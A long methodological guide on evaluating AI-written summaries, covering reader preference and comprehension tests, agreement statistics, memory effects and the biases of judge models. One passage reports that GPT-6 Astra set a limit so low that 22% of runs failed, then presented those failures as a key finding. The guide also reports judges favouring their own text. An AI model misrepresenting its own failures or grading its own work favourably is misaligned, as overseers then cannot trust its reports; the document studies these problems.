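Hiding the writers' names removes the most obvious source of bias. If the evaluator treats C's omission of the payment bug as a trade-off, they have to treat the same omission in a model run as a trade-off too. Classifying the differences before looking up who wrote each text makes it harder to be lenient to one side.

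It also helps to check whether any expert made the same choice. Expert A reported the database move, so a competent person can think it worth including. No expert left out the customer. An expert's example doesn't fully justify a choice, though, because experts make mistakes, and A may have made one here.

Omissions are harder to excuse when they form a pattern over many days. Suppose colleagues had a serious disagreement on 15 days, and the experts reported it on 12 of them but the model on only one. The model may have had something better to report on any single day, but the team leader would hardly ever learn from its summaries that people disagreed. The evaluator should therefore classify the pattern as well as each case, and this pattern is a weakness even if no single summary contains an error.

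An evaluator can also test whether the difference between two versions is only a matter of taste. If it is, readers should make the same decisions with either version, in about the same time. Dense, noun-heavy sentences may each look harmless, but if a page of them takes longer to read, the style is a trade-off rather than a matter of taste.

Removing the category would cause the opposite problem, because every difference from the experts' writing would then count against the model. Some headache specialists took the absence of mistakes as a sign that a machine had written the text, so a model scored on its resemblance to experts could raise its score by adding typos.

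The objection is still a good reason for caution. When people can't agree on whether a difference makes a summary less useful to the reader, the evaluator should record it as an open trade-off until readers have tried both versions. The evaluator should treat the team's login dispute this way for now. The team leader has to decide what to deal with first, so reading about an unresolved dispute probably helps them more than reading about a finished database move, but nobody has asked them yet.

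## Ask readers and test what the summary does for them

Expert B's summary and the model's run M4 both meet the brief and differ in only two of their five units. B includes the login dispute and the security review, while M4 includes the budget and the database move. To find out which pair is more useful, an evaluator has to turn to readers. The evaluator can ask them which summary they prefer, or give each reader one summary and check what that reader then knows and does.

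### Ratings, paired choices and best-worst choices

On a *rating scale*, readers score each text, for example from 1 to 5 for usefulness. In a *paired choice*, they say which of two texts they would rather have received. In a *best-worst choice*, they pick the most and least useful of several texts, often four.

The effort each method takes depends on how much people have to read. A reader who rates the example's seven summaries reads seven texts. Seven summaries form 21 pairs, so a reader who compares every pair reads 42. When a reader picks the best and worst of four texts, that settles five of the six pairs, because the best text beats the other three and both middle texts beat the worst. Seven well-chosen sets of four include every pair twice and take 28 readings. A summary's score is the number of times readers chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, all divided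 by the number of times they saw it.

Only ratings can show that all the summaries are poor or let the evaluator compare this month with last month. When readers choose between summaries instead, M1 can beat M2 even though both leave out the customer. But people use rating scales differently, so one reader's 3 can mean the same as another's 4, and if everyone gives nearly everything a 4 or 5, the scores hardly separate the texts. Choices avoid these problems, but best-worst choices are tiring with long texts because the reader has to keep four in mind at once.

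All three methods can reward length. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, 189 patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. About 65% preferred GPT-4o's answers and 18.5% preferred the physicians'. But the model's answers were 607 characters long and the physicians' were 262. The model led slightly on clarity (4.8 against 4.6) and by much more on completeness (4.5 against 3.4) and empathy (4.1 against 3.2), both of which are easier to show in a longer answer. The preference was also stronger among patients with less education, so the overall figure depends partly on who took part.

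The order in which people read two versions can also affect their responses. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a survey in which 1,815 people read original radiology reports and versions simplified by a model. They understood the simplified versions better and felt less anxious after reading them. But everyone read the original first, so some of the improvement could come from reading the same findings a second time. The usual remedy is to have half the readers start with the simplified version.

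Besides hiding the writers' names, the evaluator should use the same layout for every text, so that the format doesn't reveal who wrote it. The comparison is still unfair if the texts have different purposes. In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, readers did not know which version they had and rated the simplified report much higher. The researchers warn that this is partly because the original was written for doctors and the simplified version for patients.

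### Measuring agreement

Before averaging the answers, the evaluator should find out how far the readers agree. The simplest measure is how often two of them give the same answer, but they would sometimes do so by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two readers each mark 20 summaries as useful or not useful, and agree on 16 of them, or 80%. If each reader calls half the summaries useful, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.60. If each calls 18 of the 20 useful, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to −0.11. A low kappa can mean that the readers found nearly all the summaries useful but disagreed about which few were not, so it makes sense to report the raw agreement alongside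 kappa.

*Krippendorff's alpha* also corrects for chance. It works for any number of raters and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the texts, as opposed to the raters. Some versions of it describe one rater's scores, and others describe the average of a whole panel, which is steadier. If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k raters has:

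rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With five raters, a modest reliability of 0.57 becomes 0.87.

### A tested rating form: PDSQI-9

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PDSQI-9, a form for rating model-written summaries of a patient's earlier medical notes. A doctor reads such a summary before a first appointment with the patient. A panel of nine people, including three physicians, adapted an older form for notes that doctors write themselves. They dropped two criteria that they thought other criteria covered, and added one on citations and one on stigmatising language. They then wrote scoring instructions, which three senior physicians tried out until they agreed on the wording.

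The nine criteria are whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct, and whether it cites the notes, draws the information together and avoids stigmatising language. "Up-to-date" was one of the dropped criteria, but a daily summary probably needs it as a separate item because a release date can change between morning and afternoon. Hagland (2026) reports in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* that nurses who reviewed 117 postoperative summaries found that AI could make surgeons' notes clearer, but raised doubts about timeliness as well as accuracy.

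To test the form on both good and bad summaries, Croxford and colleagues had GPT-4o and two smaller models summarise the notes of 200 patients, and told the models to make mistakes in some of the summaries. Seven physicians practised on shared cases and then produced 779 evaluations. The median evaluation took about 10 or 11 minutes, including reading the notes, so the evaluations took roughly 140 hours of physicians' time in total.

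The headline results look contradictory, with an ICC of 0.867, which the researchers call strong, and an alpha of 0.575, which they call moderate. Most of the gap comes from what the two figures describe. The ICC is for the average of a panel, and by the formula above, an ICC of 0.867 for five raters corresponds to about 0.57 for one. A team that can afford only one rater should expect the lower figure. The same holds for the separate criteria:

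| Criterion | ICC (panel average) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the notes | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Succinct | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Thorough | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Accurate | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Useful | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensible | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The physicians agreed most on features that anyone can see on the page, and much less on usefulness. Their agreement on comprehensibility was low because, again, kappa can be low when scores vary little. The median score was 5, and nobody gave any summary a 1.

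Scores on the form clearly separated GPT-4o's summaries without planted errors from the small models' deliberately flawed ones. This is an easy test, and it doesn't show that the form can distinguish between two good summaries. The nine criteria also give fewer than nine independent results, because the scores for citations, usefulness, organisation and succinctness tended to rise and fall together. Well-organised summaries may be more useful, or a good first impression may have raised all four scores.

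As the notes got longer, the scores for thoroughness fell (a correlation of −0.31) and the physicians disagreed more (0.26). Summaries of busy days may therefore need more raters than summaries of quiet days.

### Why readers disagree

Some raters are careless. For *PersonalSum*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) paid members of the public to summarise Norwegian news articles. The system automatically rejected work from anyone who took less than five minutes or failed a comprehension quiz. Even so, only 668 of the first 1,395 summaries met the researchers' standards. The rest included incoherent texts, texts that didn't match the passages they cited, and texts in English.

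A vague question can also make careful people disagree. Croxford and colleagues asked physicians whether the notes gave the summary an opportunity for "abstraction", meaning a chance to combine information instead of repeating it. The physicians were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries. Five people tossing coins would be unanimous about 6% of the time. Trained physicians are unlikely to have been guessing, so they probably understood the question in different ways.

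Finally, readers may need different things. An agreement coefficient comes out low in all of these cases, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart. The evaluator can show some readers the same pair of summaries again after a week or more, in the opposite order and mixed with new pairs. If all readers shared the same preferences and differed only through careless mistakes, two readers would agree about as often as one reader agrees with themselves. If readers repeat their own choice 90% of the time but match another reader's only 50% of the time, careless mistakes can't explain the gap.

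Repeat ratings don't show whether readers disagree because the question is vague or because their needs differ, since a reader can misread a question the same way twice. To find out, the evaluator asks readers for a one-sentence reason with each choice.

| Cause | Same reader a week later | Written reasons | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or indifference | Often chooses differently | General, or don't fit the text | Train or replace raters, and allow "no preference" |
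| Vague question | Usually chooses the same | Answer different questions | Reword the question and ask again |
| Different needs | Usually chooses the same | Name the same difference but value it differently | Report the groups separately |

People can't always explain their own choices, so the reasons readers give are only a guide. Specific reasons are more useful than general ones like "B reads better." If a reader says "B mentions the security review, and I have to prepare for it," the evaluator can check that against the summaries and the reader's job.

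### Thirty of fifty readers

Suppose 50 people who will receive the team's daily summary choose between M4 and B without knowing who wrote which. Half of them are engineers and half are managers.

| Readers | Prefer M4 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| Engineers | 22 of 25 | 88% | 70% to 96% |
| Managers | 8 of 25 | 32% | 17% to 52% |

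The engineers clearly prefer M4, and the managers probably prefer B. An evaluator who looked only at the top row would report a slight preference for the model's summary that could easily be chance. The gap between the groups is 56 percentage points, with an interval of about 29 to 73. This is far too large to be chance, as long as the evaluator planned to compare engineers with managers before looking at the answers. Anyone who also compares readers by age, office and length of service will eventually find a difference that is only chance.

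This doesn't show in the overall agreement rate. Two readers picked at random choose the same summary 51% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Two engineers agree 78% of the time, but an engineer and a manager agree only 36%. The readers' written reasons might explain the split. Perhaps the engineers have to change their code because of the database move, while the managers approved the budget themselves and still have to settle the login dispute.

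The 60% also depends on the evaluator having invited equal numbers of managers and engineers. If the summary goes to 40 managers and 10 engineers, the expected share for M4 is 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 88%, or 43%, and B wins. M4 has a majority only if engineers make up more than about a third of the readers.

Many evaluations are too small to detect anything like this. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) tested corrected news summaries with three evaluators and 50 examples, which the researchers consider enough only for a preliminary check. Three evaluators reveal almost nothing about how readers vary, though 50 examples give some idea of how the summaries do.

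### Keep the disagreement or report one figure?

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that researchers who collect judgements of texts wrongly assume that each text has one true label and treat disagreement as a defect. Disagreement can show that a text is ambiguous or that the categories don't fit it. In 2022, Barbara Plank called such disagreement "human label variation" and urged researchers to account for it when they build data sets and when they train and evaluate models. If the evaluator of the daily summary stores only "M4 wins, 60%", nobody can later recover the managers' view or recalculate the result for a different readership.

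*PersonalSum* suggests that such differences are common. Zhang and colleagues asked readers to summarise each article according to their own interests and mark the sentences they used. The final collection has 1,099 summaries by 39 readers, covering 441 articles. The researchers divided each article into five equal parts and found that, of the 389 articles with more than one summary, 353 had summaries that drew on different parts. For the other 36, the readers still picked different sentences. Model-written summaries drew heavily on the opening of the article, while the readers' choices were spread fairly evenly across it.

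The researchers told readers to follow their own interests, so the study doesn't show how much readers would differ when summarising for a common purpose. Nobody summarised the same article twice, so some of the variation may be chance. The collection is better evidence that one generic summary will miss what many readers care about. Adapting summaries to individual readers was difficult with GPT-3.5, though newer models may do better. When the researchers gave it examples of a reader's earlier summaries and told it what had interested that reader, its average ROUGE-1 against the reader's own summary rose only from 37.9 to 38.4. With articles on related topics, the best result was 40.2, compared with 37.6 for a generic summary. Ten examples worked less well than two, perhaps because a person's interests vary from article to article.

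A single figure is practical when the company can send only one summary to everyone, because a table of subgroup results doesn't determine which summary to send. Results from small groups are also unreliable. Fifty readers split into ten groups of five would produce ten percentages, most of them too uncertain to use. A single figure is reasonable if the evaluator decides beforehand how to combine the groups, for instance by weighting each one by its share of the readership, and keeps the individual answers.

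In this case the company may not need to choose, because a model can write one version for engineers and another for managers with little extra work, which a human writer rarely can. The evaluator would then test each version with the people who will read it.

### What readers understand and decide

Preferences show what readers like. To find out what readers learn from a summary, the evaluator randomly gives each reader one version and then asks questions whose answers are in the source. No one has to write an ideal summary for this test. The evaluator could ask the software team when the release will go out, whether the payment bug still exists and which customer needs a call.

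The correct answers have to come from the source. If the evaluator takes them from the summary, a reader of M2 who answers that the team has fixed the bug gets full marks for believing a false statement. Technical University of Munich's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025) describes a trial in which reports simplified by a language model helped patients. But one of the researchers, Prucker, warned that patients could receive incorrect information about their illness if no specialist checked the texts, and The ASCO Post reports that the model had introduced clinically relevant errors. Patients may understand such a report perfectly and still be mistaken about their condition.

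The questions also have to cover something that differs between the versions. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, members of the public and healthcare students understood the model's letter better and were more satisfied with it. The only item that showed no difference between the letters in either group was the date of the follow-up appointment, which both letters stated clearly. For the same reason, you can separate M4 from B by asking readers which meeting needs preparation, but not by asking whether the release has moved.

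A trial at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia compared model-written and human-written summaries. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 133 patients with breast cancer that had not spread read plain-language summaries of medical evidence from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research. The researchers randomly assigned 67 patients to read Cochrane's own Croatian summaries and 66 to read versions by ChatGPT-4o. Each patient read one summary on exercise during treatment and one on psychological support. The main outcome was how strongly the patients intended to follow the advice, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured comprehension, trust, clarity and confidence in the decision.

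They found no significant overall difference on any of these, but the effect of the version on comprehension, intention and confidence depended on the topic. For example, the model's version of the psychological summary left patients significantly more confident about their decision. An evaluator who had tested only that topic would have reported an advantage for the model. A team that tests its daily summaries only on release days could be misled in the same way.

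A small trial can miss a real effect, so the researchers also ran *equivalence tests* to see whether they could rule out a difference large enough to matter. The results supported equivalence for intention, comprehension, trust and clarity, but not for confidence. The researchers added these tests after the trial, which makes them weaker evidence than planned tests. Patients who intend to exercise also may not do so, and the trial did not follow them to find out whether they did.

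A sample of this size could also miss a real difference between versions of the software team's summary. If 60% of one group answered a question correctly and 80% of the other, the evaluator would need about 80 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small team can randomize days instead of people. Each morning, the evaluator tosses a coin to decide which version the team leader gets, then records what the leader does first, how long it takes and what they miss. The events change every day, so yesterday's summary doesn't reveal today's answers.

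### Saving time before a consultation

In November 2026, two medical news sites reported on patients who received model-written explanations before seeing a doctor. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026) says that patients who read summaries in everyday language reported better interactions. Redacción Médica's *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (2026) describes a German study that found modestly higher satisfaction and shorter consultations but did not examine effects on patients' health.

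Both reports probably refer to one of two randomised trials planned for the neurosurgery department of Dresden's university hospital and described in *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025). A language model would turn referral letters and discharge summaries into everyday language, and medical staff would check the result before the patient read it. The planned outcomes included how well patients thought the doctor communicated, how difficult the doctor found the conversation and how long it lasted.

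Measuring both sides of the conversation is a good idea, because a text can save one person's time by using another's. If staff spend ten minutes checking a summary that shortens the consultation by five, the hospital loses time, though the patient may still benefit. The trials also compare a checked text with no such text, so a gain would show that patients benefit from a plain explanation, but not that a model writes a better one than a person. For the team's daily summary, the evaluator should count the time people spend reading it, correcting it and opening the original messages.

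### What readers remember

A summary can also change what people remember of events they saw themselves. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first tested how well models summarise a simple event, using two animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian at a junction. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times, with instructions to be factual and write at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and every one contained at least seven mistakes.

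The test had only two clips and one prompt, and describing a video is a different task from condensing written messages, so these rates don't apply to a daily summary. But a reader who hadn't seen the clip would have had no reason to suspect that a long, fluent description of a junction left anything out.

In the second part of the study, 331 people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. Some read a summary that described the road sign correctly, while others read one that replaced a stop sign with a yield sign, or the reverse. They were then asked which of the two signs they had seen in the clip. Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one. They still remembered the clip in general, since 96.6% knew whether it showed day or night.

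The readers who scored 44.8% may have been guessing, although SmarterArticles describes the result as worse than a coin toss. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 37% to 52%, which includes 50%. The score is still far below 83.6%. The answers also don't show whether the memory itself had changed or whether people trusted the text more than a memory they were unsure of. A warning label seems unlikely to help. According to 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), telling people that AI had written the summary made no difference, and neither did how much they trusted AI.

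The researchers themselves put the wrong sign into the summaries, using text from other model outputs. The experiment therefore shows how a specific, plausible error can affect memory. It did not test the effect of leaving out the collision, and people who saw a car hit someone may well remember it anyway.

On the software team, the developer who worked on the bug will surely notice M2's false claim that it is fixed, but a colleague who only glanced at the 16:40 message might remember the summary's version the next day. To test for this, the evaluator can have people who were present read the summary, then ask them a day later what happened, without letting them reread it.

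### When readers prefer the less useful summary

Readers often prefer the text that also helps them most, as with the discharge letters. Preference and effect are most likely to differ when the text has a fault that readers can't see. A reader of M1 can judge whether it is clear and short, but can't notice that it omits the unhappy customer without knowing that the customer exists. A poll of people who had not read the messages could favour M1 over a clumsier summary that mentions the customer, even though a team leader relying on M1 would call the wrong people in the morning.

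Medical answers have a similar problem. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, found that people often rated chatbots' replies to patients at least as highly as doctors' replies. But replies rated well for communication were not reliably safer or more usable. Replies that people found more empathetic sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm.

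A summary can also be pleasant to read because it makes a conflict look smaller. *First Impressions* (Govers et al., 2026) found that AI summaries of online discussions made readers think polarised threads were balanced. Showing what percentage of commenters agreed didn't solve the problem, because it made readers more likely to conform to the majority. If the team's summary says colleagues "discussed options for the login page", a manager may like its calm tone and see no reason to step in.

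The evaluator should therefore measure preference and effect in the same session. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* did this by asking patients how clear a text seemed and giving them multiple-choice questions about its content. If the two results conflict, the brief can help the evaluator decide between them. The team leader reads the summary to choose what to deal with first, so the evaluator should prefer the version that leads to better choices, even if readers like it less. But if they dislike it so much that they stop opening it, it won't improve their choices, and the evaluator should look for a way to make it easier to read while keeping what made it useful.

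## Check a judge model before relying on it

A judge model can compare expert B's summary with M4 every morning, in seconds and for very little money. Fifty readers can make the comparison once, but they won't repeat it daily. Before relying on the judge model, the evaluator needs to know which mistakes it makes and whether its choices match the readers' choices.

### How a judge model works

The evaluator gives the judge the source, one or more summaries and a rubric. The judge returns a score, a choice between the summaries, or a list of the criteria that a summary meets. For the software team, the criteria could be that the summary contains everything the brief requires and that the messages support each claim. The judge can't check the second criterion without the source. For example, M2's sentence about the fixed bug looks fine to anyone who hasn't seen the 16:40 message.

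A judge's verdict, like a summary, can change from run to run. If the service provides token probabilities, the evaluator can use them to average the possible scores instead of taking the single score the judge prints. For example, if the judge gives 70% probability to a score of 4 and 30% to a score of 5, the average is 4.3. If the service doesn't provide token probabilities, the evaluator can run the judge several times and average the results.

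### Order and length

Judges from several model families tend to favour a text because of its position, such as coming first. To check for this, the evaluator shows the judge every pair in both orders. If the judge compares 40 pairs and chooses the same summary both times in 28 of them, its choices in the other 12 depended on the order, and the evaluator should count those pairs as ties. The share of order-dependent choices varies between judges, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

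Length can distort verdicts in either direction. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general tendency to reward longer texts even when the extra words add nothing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues) found that GPT-4 heavily penalised summaries of one or two sentences, while LLaMA3-70B tended to rate long summaries as irrelevant when experts did not. A simple check is to add a sentence to M4 that repeats something already in it. This makes the summary slightly worse, so a judge that raises its score is rewarding length.

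### Preference for its own text

Judges can also favour text they wrote themselves. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight judges on medical answers. For each answer, the paper compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the rank given by a panel of other models. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. Judges also favoured answers by other models from their own family by about the same amount, so a model from the same family as the writer is not an independent judge.

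Hiding the writer's name does little to reduce the bias. In the study, revealing it reduced the bias by about 8%, although one would expect an increase. Removing the rubric also made little difference, since seven of the eight judges still showed the preference.

Yang and colleagues found a more mixed result. They had two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score answers by 20 models on a ten-point scale, and kept pairs of answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then compared how often a judge chose its own answer in these pairs with how often it chose other models' answers. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own text, nine were biased against it, and three were close to neutral. More capable models were often no fairer. Having judges compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

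The two studies use different standards, which may explain some of the conflict. One uses a panel's ranks, which reflect whatever the panel's members have in common. The other treats texts as equal in quality if two models judged them equal. Three experts who grouped difficult cases by quality agreed with those models on 79.8% of pairs, so some of the pairs judged equal were probably unequal.

Apparent self-preference may also be uncertainty. A judge that can't solve a maths problem may not detect that its own solution is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore used models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of maths problems, this reduced the measured preference by about 99% on average, although Qwen2.5-72B's was still 20.0%, down from 54.1%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, seven of the eleven models still had a statistically significant preference.

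Ordinary office work is closer to writing a daily summary. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria and did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

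In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models, and again none of the six met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor reason to trust a model's work or its judgment of other people's work. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Perhaps they were biased towards their own text or failed to detect what made the human work better. Either way, an evaluator who used them to compare M4 with B would have the same problem.

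The safest judge is a model from a different family than any of the models being evaluated. The evaluator should also have two or three outside models rank the same summaries. If the judge ranks its own summary above an expert's on 18 of 20 days, and the outside models agree on 11 of those days, people should read the summaries for the other seven, because the outside models may be wrong too.

### High scores and missed faults

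Judge models often give nearly everything a 4 or a 5. In *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?* (2025), Donati, Savino and Torroni tested this with 50 summaries of ten Italian news articles. They had GPT-4o write summaries with deliberate weaknesses, such as a jumbled order or awkward phrasing, and reviewed them by hand. An expert then scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, faithfulness, fluency, relevance and order. Most of the 24 judge models gave higher scores than the expert, especially for fluency and coherence, even though the models' instructions included examples from the whole scale.

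The models also ranked the summaries very differently from the expert. The abstract gives correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 for criteria such as relevance, but the highest overall correlation in the results is 0.277, for o4-mini, and GPT-4o's is 0.064. Some of the disagreement may reflect the expert's own taste, since there was only one expert. Most of the models were also small, and all are older than today's best.

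The larger models agreed with each other much more than with the expert. GPT-4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with GPT-4o's and 0.725 with those of Qwen 3 14B, a model from another company. Two judges that agree may share biases, so their agreement doesn't show that either scores accurately.

An average score also hides whether a judge can find the few bad summaries, which is often the reason for using one. Li and colleagues tested this on the *SummEval* news summaries. They treated ratings of 1 to 3 by experienced developers of summarisation systems as unacceptable. By that standard, 9.6% of the summaries were unacceptable for faithfulness, so a judge that approved everything would be right 90.4% of the time without finding a single bad one. *Recall*, here the share of bad summaries that the judge flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged summaries that really are bad, are more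 informative:

| Fault | Bad summaries | GPT-4's recall | GPT-4's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | 40.9% | 48% | 79% |
| Unfaithful | 9.6% | 71% | 65% |
| Badly written | 7.1% | 43% | 52% |
| Poor choice of content | 21.1% | 69% | 44% |

Out of 100 such summaries, about 41 would be incoherent. GPT-4 would flag about 25 summaries, 20 of them correctly, and miss the other 21 incoherent ones. Newer judges may well do better, but the evaluator can repeat the check with any model by adding deliberately damaged summaries to the test. For the software team, these could be M4 without the unhappy customer, M4 with M2's false claim added, and M4 with its sentences shuffled. If all three still get a 4, the judge's scores are not much use.

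Judge models also mix up criteria. In some cases that Li and colleagues reviewed, a model lowered a summary's coherence score because a statement contradicted the source. That error should have lowered the faithfulness score instead. An evaluator using the coherence score to check the summary's ordering would wrongly conclude that the ordering needed work.

### Panels of judges

Combining several judges could cancel out their individual weaknesses. Earlier work on short factual answers found that a panel of cheap models matched human judgments better than one expensive model. Li and colleagues tested whether this also works for summaries by averaging three models' scores and measuring how well the panel separated acceptable from unacceptable summaries. The table uses F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the acceptable and unacceptable groups.

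| Criterion | Best strong model | Three strong models | Best cheaper model | Three cheaper models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Faithfulness | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fluency | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Relevance | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The strong panel (GPT-4, LLaMA3-70B and Claude Sonnet) was slightly better than its best member on all four criteria, but the cheaper panel was worse than its best member on three of them. Larger panels added little. The strong panel's gains are small enough that they could partly come from choosing its members on the same summaries used to test it. A team with a limited budget would probably do better to pay for one good judge model and spend the rest on human readers.

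### Why majority agreement brings back the answer key

Evaluators usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. *Reading Subtext* (2024), an early test of this kind for summaries, had GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarize unpublished stories and asked the stories' writers to rate the summaries. Judge models' ratings did not correlate well with the writers'. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the writers were unusually well placed to tell what a summary had missed.

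Most tests use several raters and combine their answers into one "gold" label per text, often the majority's choice. In the software team's example, 30 of 50 readers preferred M4, so the label is "M4" and the other 20 answers are lost. The label then becomes the answer key, as expert A's summary did, and anyone who chooses B is marked wrong.

Imagine one judge that always chooses M4 and another that chooses M4 in 60% of its runs and B in 40%, like the readers. Against the majority label, the first gets 100% and the second 60%. Comparing them with randomly chosen readers instead of the label doesn't solve the problem:

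Always M4: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 60%

Same split as the readers: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

The judge that reproduces the split in readers' opinions therefore agrees with readers less often than the judge that always picks the majority's choice and ignores the other two fifths. Always picking the majority's choice is harmless if the company only needs to know which of two summaries to send to everyone, but it misleads an evaluator who wants to know how strongly readers prefer a system. If readers split 60 to 40 in favour of the model on each of 100 days, the majority-picking judge would report that the model won every time, even though 40% of the readers' choices went to the expert.

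Reproducing the overall split also falls short, because it doesn't account for differences between readers. A judge given each reader's job could choose M4 for engineers and B for managers, which would match the choices of 22 of the 25 engineers and 17 of the 25 managers, or 78% of all readers.

### Compare the whole spread of answers

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the judge's probabilities are from the readers' choices:

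D = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of readers who gave answer i, and qᵢ is the judge's probability for it. The divergence is 0 if the two match and grows quickly when the judge gives very little probability to an answer that many people chose. For M4 against B:

| Judge's probability for M4 | Agreement with a random reader | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0 |
| 90% | 58% | 0.31 |
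| 99% | 59.8% | 1.18 |

As the judge becomes more certain, its agreement with readers rises, but its picture of their opinions gets worse.

*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* applied this measure to scores from 1 to 5 on the *SummEval* summaries and to choices between two chatbot answers. It compared untrained judges with versions of the small model Qwen2.5-7B trained on people's ratings. "Match" is how often the judge's most likely answer was the one people chose most often.

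| Judge | Summaries: divergence | Summaries: match | Chatbot answers: divergence | Chatbot answers: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 2.82 | 35.2% | 2.48 | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 4.94 | 22.7% | 3.36 | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the most frequent answer | 0.74 | 45.8% | 0.83 | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the whole spread | 0.52 | 46.6% | 0.68 | 63.6% |

A judge that gave each of the five scores a 20% chance would have a divergence of at most ln 5, or 1.61. GPT-4o's divergence on the summaries was 2.82, so its probabilities matched the spread of people's opinions less closely than equal probabilities would have. It must often have assigned nearly all the probability to a score that few people gave.

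For the chatbot answers, the choice of measure can change which judge looks best. GPT-4o matched the most frequent human choice more often than the trained models did, but its divergence was over three times as high as theirs. However, some of these comparisons may have had only one human rater, and so no spread of choices to reproduce.

Most of the improvement came from training on people's ratings at all, and training on the whole spread of ratings added a smaller gain. A small team won't have thousands of rated summaries, but it can calculate the divergence for a few dozen. The team needs more than two or three readers for each summary, because three readers can only split 3 to 0 or 2 to 1.

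### Ask which answers are reasonable

Even the full spread of answers can mislead if the question forces people to pick one answer when they consider several reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point to this forced choice as a cause of disagreement besides careless mistakes and different readings of the question.

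Suppose ten readers must say whether M4 is useful. Two think only "yes" is reasonable, two think only "no" is, and six could defend either. The share of "yes" answers is 80% if those six say "yes" when in doubt, but only 20% if they say "no". A judge that shares the six readers' view of the summary but resolves doubt the other way will look badly wrong.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people to select every answer they consider reasonable. They call the selected answers a *response set*. The evaluator gives the judge the same instruction and compares how often people and the judge include each answer. A simpler option is to add a "both are reasonable" answer and tell the people and the judge when to use it.

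The evaluator should also check the decisions that depend on the ratings. For example, a team might hold back any summary that at least 30% of readers would reasonably call misleading. The evaluator can measure how often the judge's ratings and the readers' ratings would lead the team to hold back the same summaries, and whether using the judge's ratings would lead it to hold back too many or too few overall.

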